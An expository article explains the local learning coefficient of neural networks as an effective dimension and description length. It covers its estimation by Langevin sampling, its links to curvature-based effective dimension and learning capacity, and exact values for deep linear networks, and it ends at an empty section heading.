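# Reading the local learning coefficient of a neural network as effective dimension and description length

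## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of a neural network's loss function around a particular setting of its weights. It measures how quickly the region of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss decreases. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to individual trained networks and proposed a way to estimate the LLC by random sampling.

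Researchers became interested in the learning coefficient because parameter counts are a poor measure of how much information a network holds. They can often remove many of the weights from a network with a hundred million, or train a much smaller network to copy its behaviour, with little damage. In an ordinary statistical model the learning coefficient equals half the parameter count, so it can be read as a corrected count. It also appears as a multiplier in the length of a code for the data, so it can be read as a measure of description length. Both readings concern the theoretical coefficient, λ. For large networks, researchers have only an estimate, λ̂, which can differ widely from λ.

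### Loss, minima and singular models

A network with weights w = (w₁, …, w_d) assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each possible output y for an input x. In a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the outputs that actually occurred. Over a training set of n examples this average is the training loss:

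L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)

The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over the whole distribution that produces the data. The theory concerns L, but nobody can compute L exactly for real text or images, so researchers use L_n instead. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, already has this form, and mean squared error does too if one assumes Gaussian noise. A setting of the weights w* is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss.

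A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Fitting a straight line through noisy points is a regular problem. A toy network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ is singular, because the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, and at (0, 0) a small change to either weight alone has no effect. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy and more complicated kinds. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, remarks that models with hierarchical layers or hidden variables are singular in general.

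### The volume law

Take a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w* itself. Choose a loss tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the weights in the ball whose population loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows a law of the form

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the LLC at w*, a positive rational number, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. A low λ therefore means that plenty of low-loss volume remains even at a strict tolerance.

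Lau and colleagues illustrate the exponent with two losses, each with two weights. One is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl. The points where this loss is below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of weights.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Within the square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, the region where the loss is below ε has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the low-loss area is about 0.0003 for the bowl and 0.76 for the cross, out of a square of area 4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the bowl's area is ten thousand times smaller, while the cross still has an area of about 0.08.

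The multiplicity matters when several directions narrow at the same rate, as the two arms of the cross do for w₁²w₂². The area inside the same square is then 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Computing λ for a harder loss means finding new coordinates in which the loss becomes a plain product of powers, as it already is in w₁²w₂⁴. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist. If the loss contains a coordinate to the power 2k, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by that coordinate to the power h, then the coordinate contributes the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it at the same point. Watanabe does this for a neural network with three weights a, b and c, whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. He finds m = 1 and λ = 3/4, which is half the λ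 of a regular model with three parameters.

Such calculations do not extend far. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish for any polynomial in two variables. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), general formulas for three-layer networks with smooth (real-analytic) activation functions are largely unknown outside special cases. Nobody has computed an exact value for a transformer.

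### Why the limit matters

We can write the same network in many ways. We can measure a weight in different units, or double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve the weights coming out. A measure of complexity should not depend on such choices, and λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves each network's loss.

Lau and colleagues prove this by bounding the change in volume. Near w*, a change of coordinates of this kind multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so the new volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). This can change the constant c in the volume law, but it does not change λ or m.

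The argument works only in the limit, because at any fixed ε the volume itself changes. Suppose we estimate the exponent as log V(ε)/log ε, then stretch one coordinate so that every volume grows tenfold. At ε = 0.01 the estimate changes by 0.5, which is large when the exponents in question are 1 and 1/4. At ε = 10⁻²⁰ it changes by 0.05, and the change keeps shrinking as ε falls. An estimate made at a finite tolerance is therefore not guaranteed to stay the same when the coordinates are rescaled. However, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that rescaling did not affect the estimated LLC in ReLU networks, given a suitable preconditioner (a matrix that adjusts the sampler's step size in each direction).

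### Global and local coefficients

Watanabe's original learning coefficient is global. It uses the same volume law, but V(ε) is the volume of all parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss anywhere in parameter space. The local version restricts the volume to the neighbourhood of one minimum.

The local and global learning coefficients can differ, as they do for the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂⁴, where every point on either axis is a global minimum. Near w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, the loss behaves like w₁², the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the LLC is 1/2. Near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, the loss behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, as it is at the origin. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima, here 1/4, because the region that shrinks most slowly makes up nearly all of the low-loss volume as ε approaches 0.

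The example also shows why the ball must be small. A ball around (0, 1) wide enough to reach the other axis would give the exponent 1/4, which belongs to different points. For a trained network the local coefficient is the relevant one, since training ends at one point in parameter space, which need not be a global minimum.

### Free energy

Volume acquires a statistical meaning through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior φ(w), a weighting over all possible parameters, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, which equals exp(−nL_n(w)). The result, once normalized, is the posterior. The free energy of a neighbourhood is the negative logarithm of this product added up over the neighbourhood, so low free energy means high posterior weight. For a neighbourhood of w* and large n it is approximately

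F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n

with a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

A rough argument shows where the middle term comes from. A parameter has nearly the same likelihood as w* if its excess loss is well below 1/n, and a negligible likelihood by comparison if the excess is many times 1/n. The total likelihood over the neighbourhood is therefore about exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives the terms in λ and m. As n grows, the tolerance 1/n shrinks, and a minimum with lower λ keeps more of its volume. If two minima have the same loss, the one with the lower λ therefore ends up with nearly all the posterior weight.

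When the losses differ, which minimum the posterior favours depends on n. Suppose one minimum has a loss higher by 0.001 and an LLC lower by 50. Its loss term is then larger by 0.001n and its complexity term smaller by 50 log n. Ignoring smaller terms, these differences are equal at about 670,000 examples. The posterior favours the simpler minimum when there are fewer examples than this and the more accurate one when there are more. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use such transitions to motivate tracking the LLC during training, but note that the general link between the Bayesian process and ordinary gradient training is not yet understood.

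The expansion holds only under certain conditions. One of these, relatively finite variance, is automatically met if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

### The estimator

The integral in the free energy is intractable for networks of any substantial size. Watanabe's method avoids it by raising the likelihood to a small power β, the inverse temperature, which flattens the posterior. When β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n(w) over this flattened posterior has the same two leading terms as the free energy, nL_n(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) from the average and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ.

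To keep the samples near one minimum, Lau and colleagues added a quadratic pull back towards w*, whose localization strength is γ. The estimator draws samples from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and returns

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

The volume law explains why this should work for any exponent. Suppose there is no pull towards w*, m = 1, and the training and population losses are the same. The volume of parameters with excess loss close to K is then proportional to K^(λ−1), and each parameter is weighted by exp(−nβK). The excess loss of a random sample therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ, so in this idealized case the result doesn't depend on the temperature. Watanabe's theorem covers any β that is a fixed multiple of 1/log n, and it also gives the size of the error due to the random choice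 of training data. For λ = 300 and a million examples, that error is around 3, which is minor compared with the error from sampling the parameters.

Rearranging the formula shows that the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at w* by λ̂/(nβ). With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an estimate of 300 means that the sampled weights had on average 0.004 more loss than w*. This relation holds by definition, even if λ̂ is far from λ, so an estimated LLC always measures how much worse the loss became, on average, at the points the sampler visited.

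The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting at w*, it repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, adding the pull towards w* and Gaussian noise. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

Some assumptions behind using λ̂ to estimate λ are unproven or may not hold in practice. Furman and Lau acknowledge that using batches instead of the full dataset removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the pull towards w* leaves the coefficient unchanged under certain conditions on γ, which they have not worked out. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, yet Hoogland and colleagues, like others before them, apply the estimator throughout training, and they report stable values when γ is large enough. If w* is not close to a minimum, the sampler can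 find points with lower loss than at w*, which can make λ̂ negative even though a true learning coefficient cannot be.

The settings used on large models also differ from the prescribed ones. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The paper calls β = 1/log n the only principled choice but judged it too small for stable estimation in its setting, and used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 instead. The estimates were on the order of hundreds. A regular model with a billion parameters would have a coefficient of 500 million, so it is unclear how to interpret an estimate of 300 for a network of that size.

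## From half the parameter count to an effective dimension

A regular model with d parameters has a learning coefficient λ of d/2, so doubling λ gives the parameter count. Doubling λ for a singular model gives its effective dimension, so a network with λ = 50 has an effective dimension of 100. Knowing where the factor of one half comes from helps show how far the effective dimension behaves like a parameter count.

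### The volume of an ellipsoid

Near a minimum of a regular model the loss is approximately quadratic. Let u₁, …, u_d be the distances from w* along the eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues, all of them positive. Then

L(w) − L(w*) ≈ ½ (h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²)

The points where this excess is below ε form an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is the product of the half-widths times C_d, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions:

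V(ε) ≈ C_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂⋯h_d)

Each of the d half-widths is proportional to √ε, so the volume scales as ε^(d/2). The square root appears because the loss grows as the square of the distance from the minimum. If ε falls to a quarter of its value, every half-width halves and the volume falls by a factor of 2^d.

The curvatures affect only the constant factor in the volume formula. Making one direction a hundred times more curved divides the volume by ten at every tolerance but doesn't change λ. As Lau and colleagues point out, d/2 is therefore the same at every minimum of a regular model, and researchers have sometimes used the logarithm of the constant to compare minima instead. This doesn't work for singular networks, because if even one eigenvalue is zero, the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume.

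### Why d/2 is the maximum

No local minimum of a smooth loss can have an LLC above d/2. To see why, take a small ball around w* and let M be a positive number at least as large as every Hessian eigenvalue in the ball. The gradient at a local minimum is zero, so Taylor's theorem gives

L(w) − L(w*) ≤ (M/2) ‖w − w*‖²

Every point closer to w* than √(2ε/M) then has excess loss below ε. The low-loss region contains a ball of that radius, so V(ε) is at least C_d (2ε/M)^(d/2). λ can't be larger than d/2, because otherwise V(ε) would shrink faster than this lower bound and eventually fall below it.

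The argument needs the loss to be smooth. A loss that rises as |u| is below ε on an interval of width 2ε, so its exponent is 1, twice the maximum of 1/2 for a smooth direction. This happens when we fit a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ. Setting θ slightly too high raises the loss in proportion to the error, and setting it too low gives some observations zero probability. ReLU networks also have kinks, but with squared error and a perfect fit, the exponent is still at most half the parameter count, because a small change in the weights changes the output by at most a proportional amount and the loss squares that change.

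For a smooth loss, an LLC estimate clearly above d/2 is therefore wrong. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a step size makes the sampler unstable and inflates the estimate. Even a perfect sampler can overestimate if it samples too far from w*. Suppose that along some directions the loss is quadratic very close to w* and linear further out. If most samples land on the linear part, each of these directions adds nearly 1 to λ̂ instead of ½. Randomness in the training data can also push an estimate slightly above d/2, so an excess of about one per cent means little.

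An estimate below d/2 passes this check but may still be wrong. Estimates for large language models are so far below d/2 that the check never rules any of them out.

### What each direction contributes

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each of d directions, the exponents add. A term u^(2k) is below ε when |u| is below ε^(1/(2k)). If the sum is below ε, every term is below ε, and if every term is below ε/d, the sum is below ε. The low-loss region therefore lies between two boxes whose sides are proportional to ε^(1/(2kᵢ)), so its volume scales as ε raised to the power Σ 1/(2kᵢ).

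A quadratic direction contributes ½ to λ, a quartic direction contributes ¼, and a direction in which the loss grows as the sixth power contributes 1/6. A completely flat direction contributes 0, because its side of the box doesn't shrink. If a model has the loss u₁² + u₂⁴ and a third weight that doesn't affect it, then λ = ½ + ¼ + 0 = ¾ and the effective dimension is 1.5.

Finding the right directions can require a change of coordinates. Watanabe's network with three weights has the excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with c′ = ab + c leaves volumes unchanged and turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes ½ to the learning coefficient and the second ¼, which gives Watanabe's value of ¾.

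Simple addition fails for the second term, a²b⁴, because it is a product. The term is zero whenever either weight is zero, so moving one weight at a time away from the origin would show two flat directions and suggest a contribution of 0. The true contribution is ¼, because moving both weights together raises the loss.

### Why the effective dimension can be a fraction

Two whole numbers seem like natural candidates for the effective dimension. One is the rank of the Hessian, or the number of directions with non-zero curvature. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) calls this rank an intuitively reasonable measure of effective dimension. The other is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of equally good solutions, or the number of directions that lead away from that set.

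If a smooth set of solutions of dimension s passes through w*, then 2λ lies between the rank of the Hessian and d − s. Each curved direction contributes ½ to λ and the remaining directions cannot contribute a negative amount, so 2λ is at least the rank. The upper bound holds because the loss grows at most quadratically with distance from the set, by the same Taylor argument as before. The low-loss region therefore contains a tube around the set whose radius is proportional to √ε in d − s directions, which makes 2λ at most d − s.

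The limits coincide when the loss is quadratic in every direction that leaves the solution set. Otherwise there can be a gap, as in some of these losses with two weights, all taken at the origin:

| Excess loss | Hessian rank | Weights minus dimension of solution set | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
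| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An effective dimension of 1 means that the low-loss volume shrinks at the same rate as in a regular model with one parameter. It doesn't mean that the data fix one weight and leave the other free, because three of these losses have an effective dimension of 1 and their solutions form a line, a single point and a cross. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an effective dimension of 1/2, and no regular model has half a parameter, so there the comparison is only figurative.

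Furman and Lau call λ itself "a kind of fractional dimension" because V(ε) scales like the volume of a λ-dimensional cube with side ε. A cube with side √ε would need 2λ dimensions to scale the same way. The dimension is therefore λ if we measure size by loss, and 2λ if we measure it by distance in weight space.

### Equipartition and heat capacity

Physics has a close parallel in the equipartition theorem. In a system at temperature T, measured in units of energy, each degree of freedom with a quadratic energy holds T/2 of energy on average. For a spring, this average does not depend on stiffness, because a stiffer spring moves less, which exactly offsets the greater energy needed for a given displacement. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) applies this result to neural networks, with the sharpness of the loss in the role of stiffness.

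The heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature, so K quadratic degrees of freedom have a heat capacity of K/2. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, match the loss with energy and the number of examples with inverse temperature. A regular model with K parameters then has the "heat capacity" K/2 when there are many examples, and a singular model has γ/2, where their γ is Watanabe's coefficient in a convention that makes it equal to 2λ. (It has nothing to do with the localization strength γ of the estimator.)

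The parallel extends to directions that are not quadratic. If the energy is u^(2k), its average is T/(2k), and dividing by T again gives ½ for a quadratic direction and ¼ for a quartic one. In the LLC estimator, the temperature is 1/(nβ) and the energy is the excess loss. Dividing the average excess loss by the temperature gives λ̂, so Lau and colleagues describe LLC estimation as measuring a heat capacity by simulating the motion of molecules. With β = 1/log n, the sampler's temperature is log n times that of the ordinary posterior, or about 14 times for a million examples.

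### The estimator on a quadratic loss

For a quadratic loss we can work out what the estimator returns, including the effect of the pull towards w*. The density it samples from becomes a product of independent Gaussians, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The data contribute nβhᵢ to the precision in direction i and the pull contributes γ, so the variance is 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average excess loss from that direction is ½hᵢ times the variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

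λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

A direction contributes nearly ½ if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ) and nearly nothing if its curvature is far below. At hᵢ = γ/(nβ) the data and the pull constrain the direction equally, and it contributes ¼. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.000014. Urdshals and colleagues' settings for Pythia put it at 10. (Furman and Lau write the pull without the factor ½, which would double the threshold, but their update rule matches the version with it.)

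The sum is an old quantity in statistics. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define the effective dimensionality of a matrix with eigenvalues hᵢ as

N_eff = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + z)

for a positive constant z. On a quadratic loss, then, λ̂ is exactly half of N_eff with z = γ/(nβ), and 2λ̂ is N_eff itself. Maddox and colleagues trace the idea to work on fitting smooth curves in 1979. Gull brought it into Bayesian statistics in 1989 for reconstructing images, and David MacKay applied it to Bayesian neural networks in 1992.

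In the Bayesian version, z comes from the prior. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with precision a, and the hᵢ are curvatures of the loss summed over all examples, then z = a. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the resulting number as a count of the directions in parameter space that the data determine. The LLC estimator does the same calculation, but centers the prior on the trained weights and counts the n examples as nβ.

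Maddox and colleagues show why the effective dimension can be far below the parameter count. In a linear model with k parameters and n < k examples, the posterior is as wide as the prior in k − n directions. The data don't constrain those directions, so the effective dimension is at most n.

The threshold has a large effect. Imagine a regular model with 1,000 parameters, in which 10 directions have curvature 1, 90 have curvature 0.01 and 900 have curvature 0.00001. All 1,000 curvatures are positive, so λ is exactly 500. With perfect sampling, the estimate depends on γ/(nβ) as follows:

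| Threshold γ/(nβ) | Estimated LLC | True LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.000001 | 459 | 500 |

This model has no redundant weights and no singularities. A low estimate can therefore come from directions in which the loss curves only weakly, so it is not by itself evidence of singular structure.

By the same formula, λ̂ can become negative if w* is not quite a minimum, because the loss may then curve slightly downwards in some directions. A direction with hᵢ equal to minus half the threshold contributes −½. If the downward curvature exceeds the threshold, the quadratic approximation has no stable average, and the sampler drifts away until the real loss stops it. A larger γ raises the threshold and shrinks these negative contributions, which is probably partly why Hoogland and colleagues found stable values during training when γ was large enough. A larger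 γ also removes directions with weak upward curvature from the count.

### What curvature misses

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* notes that N_eff, the curvature-based effective dimension, cannot exceed the rank of the Hessian. At a minimum of the population loss, that rank is at most 2λ, so N_eff is also at most 2λ. N_eff can be smaller than 2λ because it discounts weakly curved directions and leaves out directions with exactly zero curvature. Lowering the threshold brings in only the weakly curved ones.

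The loss u⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so it adds nothing to N_eff, although its LLC is ¼. The loss w₁²w₂² has an all-zero Hessian and an LLC of ½ at the point where its two lines of minima cross. Urdshals and colleagues say more generally that the theoretical basis for using the Hessian's eigenvalues to determine effective dimension remains weak.

The LLC estimator can do better because it measures the loss at the sampled points instead of relying on the Hessian. For u⁴ with nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, perfect sampling gives an estimate of almost exactly 0.25. With γ = 10,000, the estimate falls to about 0.002 because the pull keeps the samples so close to zero that the quartic term contributes almost nothing. The estimator can detect a quartic direction with a coefficient near 1 only if nβ is much larger than γ².

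The estimate converges more slowly at crossings. For example, sampling the loss w₁²w₂² with both weights between −1 and 1, no localizing pull, and nβ = 72,000 gives an estimate of about 0.42 instead of the true value of 0.5. The shortfall comes from the logarithm in the volume law and shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ).

Curvature also depends on how we parameterize the network. If we measure a weight in units twice as large, its curvature becomes four times as large, and a direction that was below the threshold may now be above it. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, with the rescaling of ReLU weights as an example, and compare only models with the same parameterization. The rank and the LLC do not change under such rescaling. The estimated LLC has a built-in threshold, so on a quadratic loss it also depends on the parameterization unless the pull and the sampler's noise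 are rescaled too.

### What the effective dimension predicts

The best reason to call 2λ a dimension is statistical. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on a new example equals the expected increase in free energy when that example joins the dataset. The free energy contains the term λ log n, and going from n to n + 1 examples raises it by about λ/n. To leading order, the expected loss on new data is therefore

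L(w₀) + λ/n

where w₀ is a parameter with the lowest possible population loss. Watanabe proved that this holds for singular models under his conditions. In a regular model the excess is d/(2n), so each parameter costs 1/(2n). LaMont and Wiggins note that this cost is the same whatever the form of the model, as equipartition would suggest, and that it explains how the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, can estimate predictive performance.

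A regular model with 1,000 parameters and 100,000 training examples has an excess loss of about 0.005 from having limited data. A singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 50 has an excess of 0.0005, and would need only a tenth of the data to match the regular model's excess. A regular model with 100 parameters would also have an excess of 0.0005, so the singular model has an effective dimension of 100 in this precise sense, even though there may be no set of 100 weights that alone produces its behavior.

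The law applies to the global coefficient under Bayesian averaging at large n. Most practitioners instead train a network by gradient descent and use the single set of weights at which training stops. Lau and colleagues expect the learning coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalization still holds there. A low λ̂ for a trained language model therefore does not imply low test loss.

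Unlike d, λ depends on the data. For example, a toy network might compute w₁w₂²x. If the true output is always zero, the excess squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴, and λ = ¼. If the true output is 6x, the solutions form a smooth curve, the loss is quadratic across it, and λ = ½. The network has two weights in both cases, but its effective dimension, 2λ, is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

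LaMont and Wiggins give the example of a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The model's three free parameters are the two rates and the proportion of each species. With 100 observations from an equal mixture, the heat capacity of the model was 1.5, half the parameter count. When all the observations came from one species, it fell to 0.61. If the second species is absent, the observations cannot determine its decay rate.

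### Learning capacity

The numbers in that example are not learning coefficients but values of a related quantity that LaMont and Wiggins call the learning capacity. Let U(N) be the expected loss on new data after learning from N examples. The learning capacity is

C(N) = −N² dU/dN

If U(N) = L(w₀) + λ/N, then C(N) = λ. Learning capacity is therefore a finite-sample version of the learning coefficient, and the two agree as N grows.

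At smaller N, the learning capacity can differ from both λ and the value the LLC estimator would return. LaMont and Wiggins work out the case of a Gaussian with K unknown means, known variance and a Gaussian prior that carries as much information as N₀ observations. The learning capacity is (K/2)/(1 + N₀/N)². The LLC estimator, run with β = 1 and a pull as strong as the prior, would return (K/2)/(1 + N₀/N). When N = N₀, the learning capacity is K/8 and the estimator would return K/4, although λ is K/2. LaMont and Wiggins compare such low values with the "freeze-out" of degrees of freedom in physics, where part of a system stops contributing to its heat capacity.

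Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured C(N) for trained networks. For each of roughly 15 dataset sizes they trained 100 networks on different samples and from different starting points, measured the loss on held-out data, fitted a smooth curve to the results and took its derivative. At the largest dataset sizes they obtained:

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
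|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are datasets of small images, and WikiText-2 is a dataset of text. A regular model would have a learning capacity of half its number of weights, so the effective dimensions are twice the values shown, or about 0.1% to 4% of the number of weights.

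The experiments also confirm that learning capacity depends on the data. Chen and colleagues trained the same fully connected network on artificial tasks whose inputs varied in many directions or in only a few. Its learning capacity was 1,117 on the hardest task and 70 on the easiest.

The numbers are rough for several reasons. Taking a derivative amplifies noise, and for the fully connected network on MNIST the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate. The formula assumes Bayesian prediction, but the loss came from individual networks trained by gradient descent. When Chen and colleagues used Langevin sampling instead, the learning capacity came out much larger. They describe their method as a way to calculate the learning coefficient itself. That requires C(N) to have stopped changing, and for AllCNN and the LSTM it had not levelled off at the largest N. If the excess loss fell as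 1/√N instead of 1/N, C(N) would keep growing in proportion to √N and never reach a limit.

Chen and colleagues suggest using learning capacity to choose between architectures. Among networks trained on the same amount of data, those with a lower learning capacity tended to have a lower test loss on images, with rank correlations of 0.40 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. On WikiText-2, a text dataset, the correlation was −0.03, so learning capacity did not help to choose between networks there.

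Another difference is that the LLC describes one point in weight space, whereas learning capacity describes a whole procedure of training on datasets of different sizes. Chen and colleagues measured learning capacity even for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no LLC because they have no weights to vary.

### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a new task, has a similarly named measure, the intrinsic dimension. Urdshals and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues (2018), describe it as the smallest dimension of a flat subspace of the weights within which training can solve the task to a chosen standard. They report that Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) needed only 200 parameters to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

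The figure of 200 for RoBERTa is an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of adjustable parameters training needs to reach an acceptable solution from a given starting point. It is not RoBERTa's effective dimension, which the LLC measures by how tightly the loss constrains the weights once training has reached a solution. In a space with three weights, a line in a random direction will typically cross a nearby surface of solutions, so one adjustable parameter may be enough to find a solution. We can't infer from this whether the existing model's solution to its original task is simple or complicated.

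The two measurements also use different losses. Intrinsic dimension depends on the new task and on how much performance the experimenter will give up, while the LLC of the pretrained model depends on the data used to define its original loss. A model with a very high effective dimension could still need few adjustments for a new task that its features already suit. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning relates to the effective dimension of the full pretrained model.

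## Deep linear networks, where the true value is known

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only what a single matrix can, so it has little use as a predictor. Its loss is highly singular because many sets of matrices have the same product. Mathematicians have an exact formula for its learning coefficient at any depth and width, which they lack for other deep networks. Lau and colleagues call these networks the most realistic setting in which theoretical values exist, so they are the main test of whether λ̂ is close to λ at scale.

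### A chain of single weights

The simplest case has one unit in every layer, so the network computes w₁w₂⋯w_L x. If the true output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁w₂⋯w_L)². This is already a product of powers, in which every weight has exponent 2 and contributes the ratio 1/2. The smallest ratio is therefore λ = 1/2, and all L weights attain it, so m = L. A regular model with L parameters has λ = L/2, so for ten weights λ is 1/2 instead of 5.

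Only the product of the weights affects the output, which is why λ matches that of a model with one parameter. Each extra weight gives another way to make the product zero and adds a factor of log(1/ε) to the low-loss volume. If the true output is 6x, no weight can be zero, so the solutions form a smooth surface. In that case λ is still 1/2, but m = 1.

### Aoyagi's formula

Miki Aoyagi published the general formula in 2024 and restated it in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025). A network with L weight matrices has L + 1 widths H₁, …, H_{L+1}, counting the input and the output. Let r be the rank of the true matrix, and let e_s = H_s − r be the spare width of layer s.

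The formula uses only the layers with the smallest spare widths. Choose ℓ + 1 layers and let S be the sum of their spare widths. The choice is correct if it meets these conditions:

- every chosen spare width is smaller than every spare width left out;
- S ≥ ℓe for every chosen spare width e;
- S < ℓe for every spare width e left out.

Now round S/ℓ up to a whole number M, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. This a is a whole number from 1 to ℓ, and it equals ℓ when S/ℓ is already whole. Then

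λ = r(H₁ + H_{L+1} − r)/2 + (S² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ e_s²

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r with the given input and output widths. The others come from the spare width, and they cancel if any layer has none. For the chain fitted to zero, S = L + 1, ℓ = L and a = 1, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = L again.

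Here is the calculation for a network with widths 10-10-10 and a true matrix of rank 2, and for the same network with one more hidden layer:

| | 10-10-10 | 10-10-10-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count d | 200 | 300 |
| Regular baseline d/2 | 100 | 150 |
| Spare widths | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| ℓ | 2 | 3 |
| S | 24 | 32 |
| M | 12 | 11 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| First term | 18 | 18 |
| Second term | 576/8 = 72 | 1026/12 = 85.5 |
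| ¼ Σ e_s² | 48 | 64 |
| λ | 42 | 39.5 |
| m | 1 | 3 |

The extra layer adds 100 weights and lowers the effective dimension from 84 to 79.

A geometric result provides a separate check. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, proved that λ for a deep linear network is half the codimension of its solution set. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because λ always equals this limit, which means that 2λ is always a whole number for these networks. In the 10-10-10 network, the largest part of the solution set consists of pairs of matrices that both have rank 6. It has 116 dimensions, so λ = (200 − 116)/2 = 42. With the extra layer, the solution set has 221 dimensions, so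 λ = (300 − 221)/2 = 39.5.

### What depth does to λ

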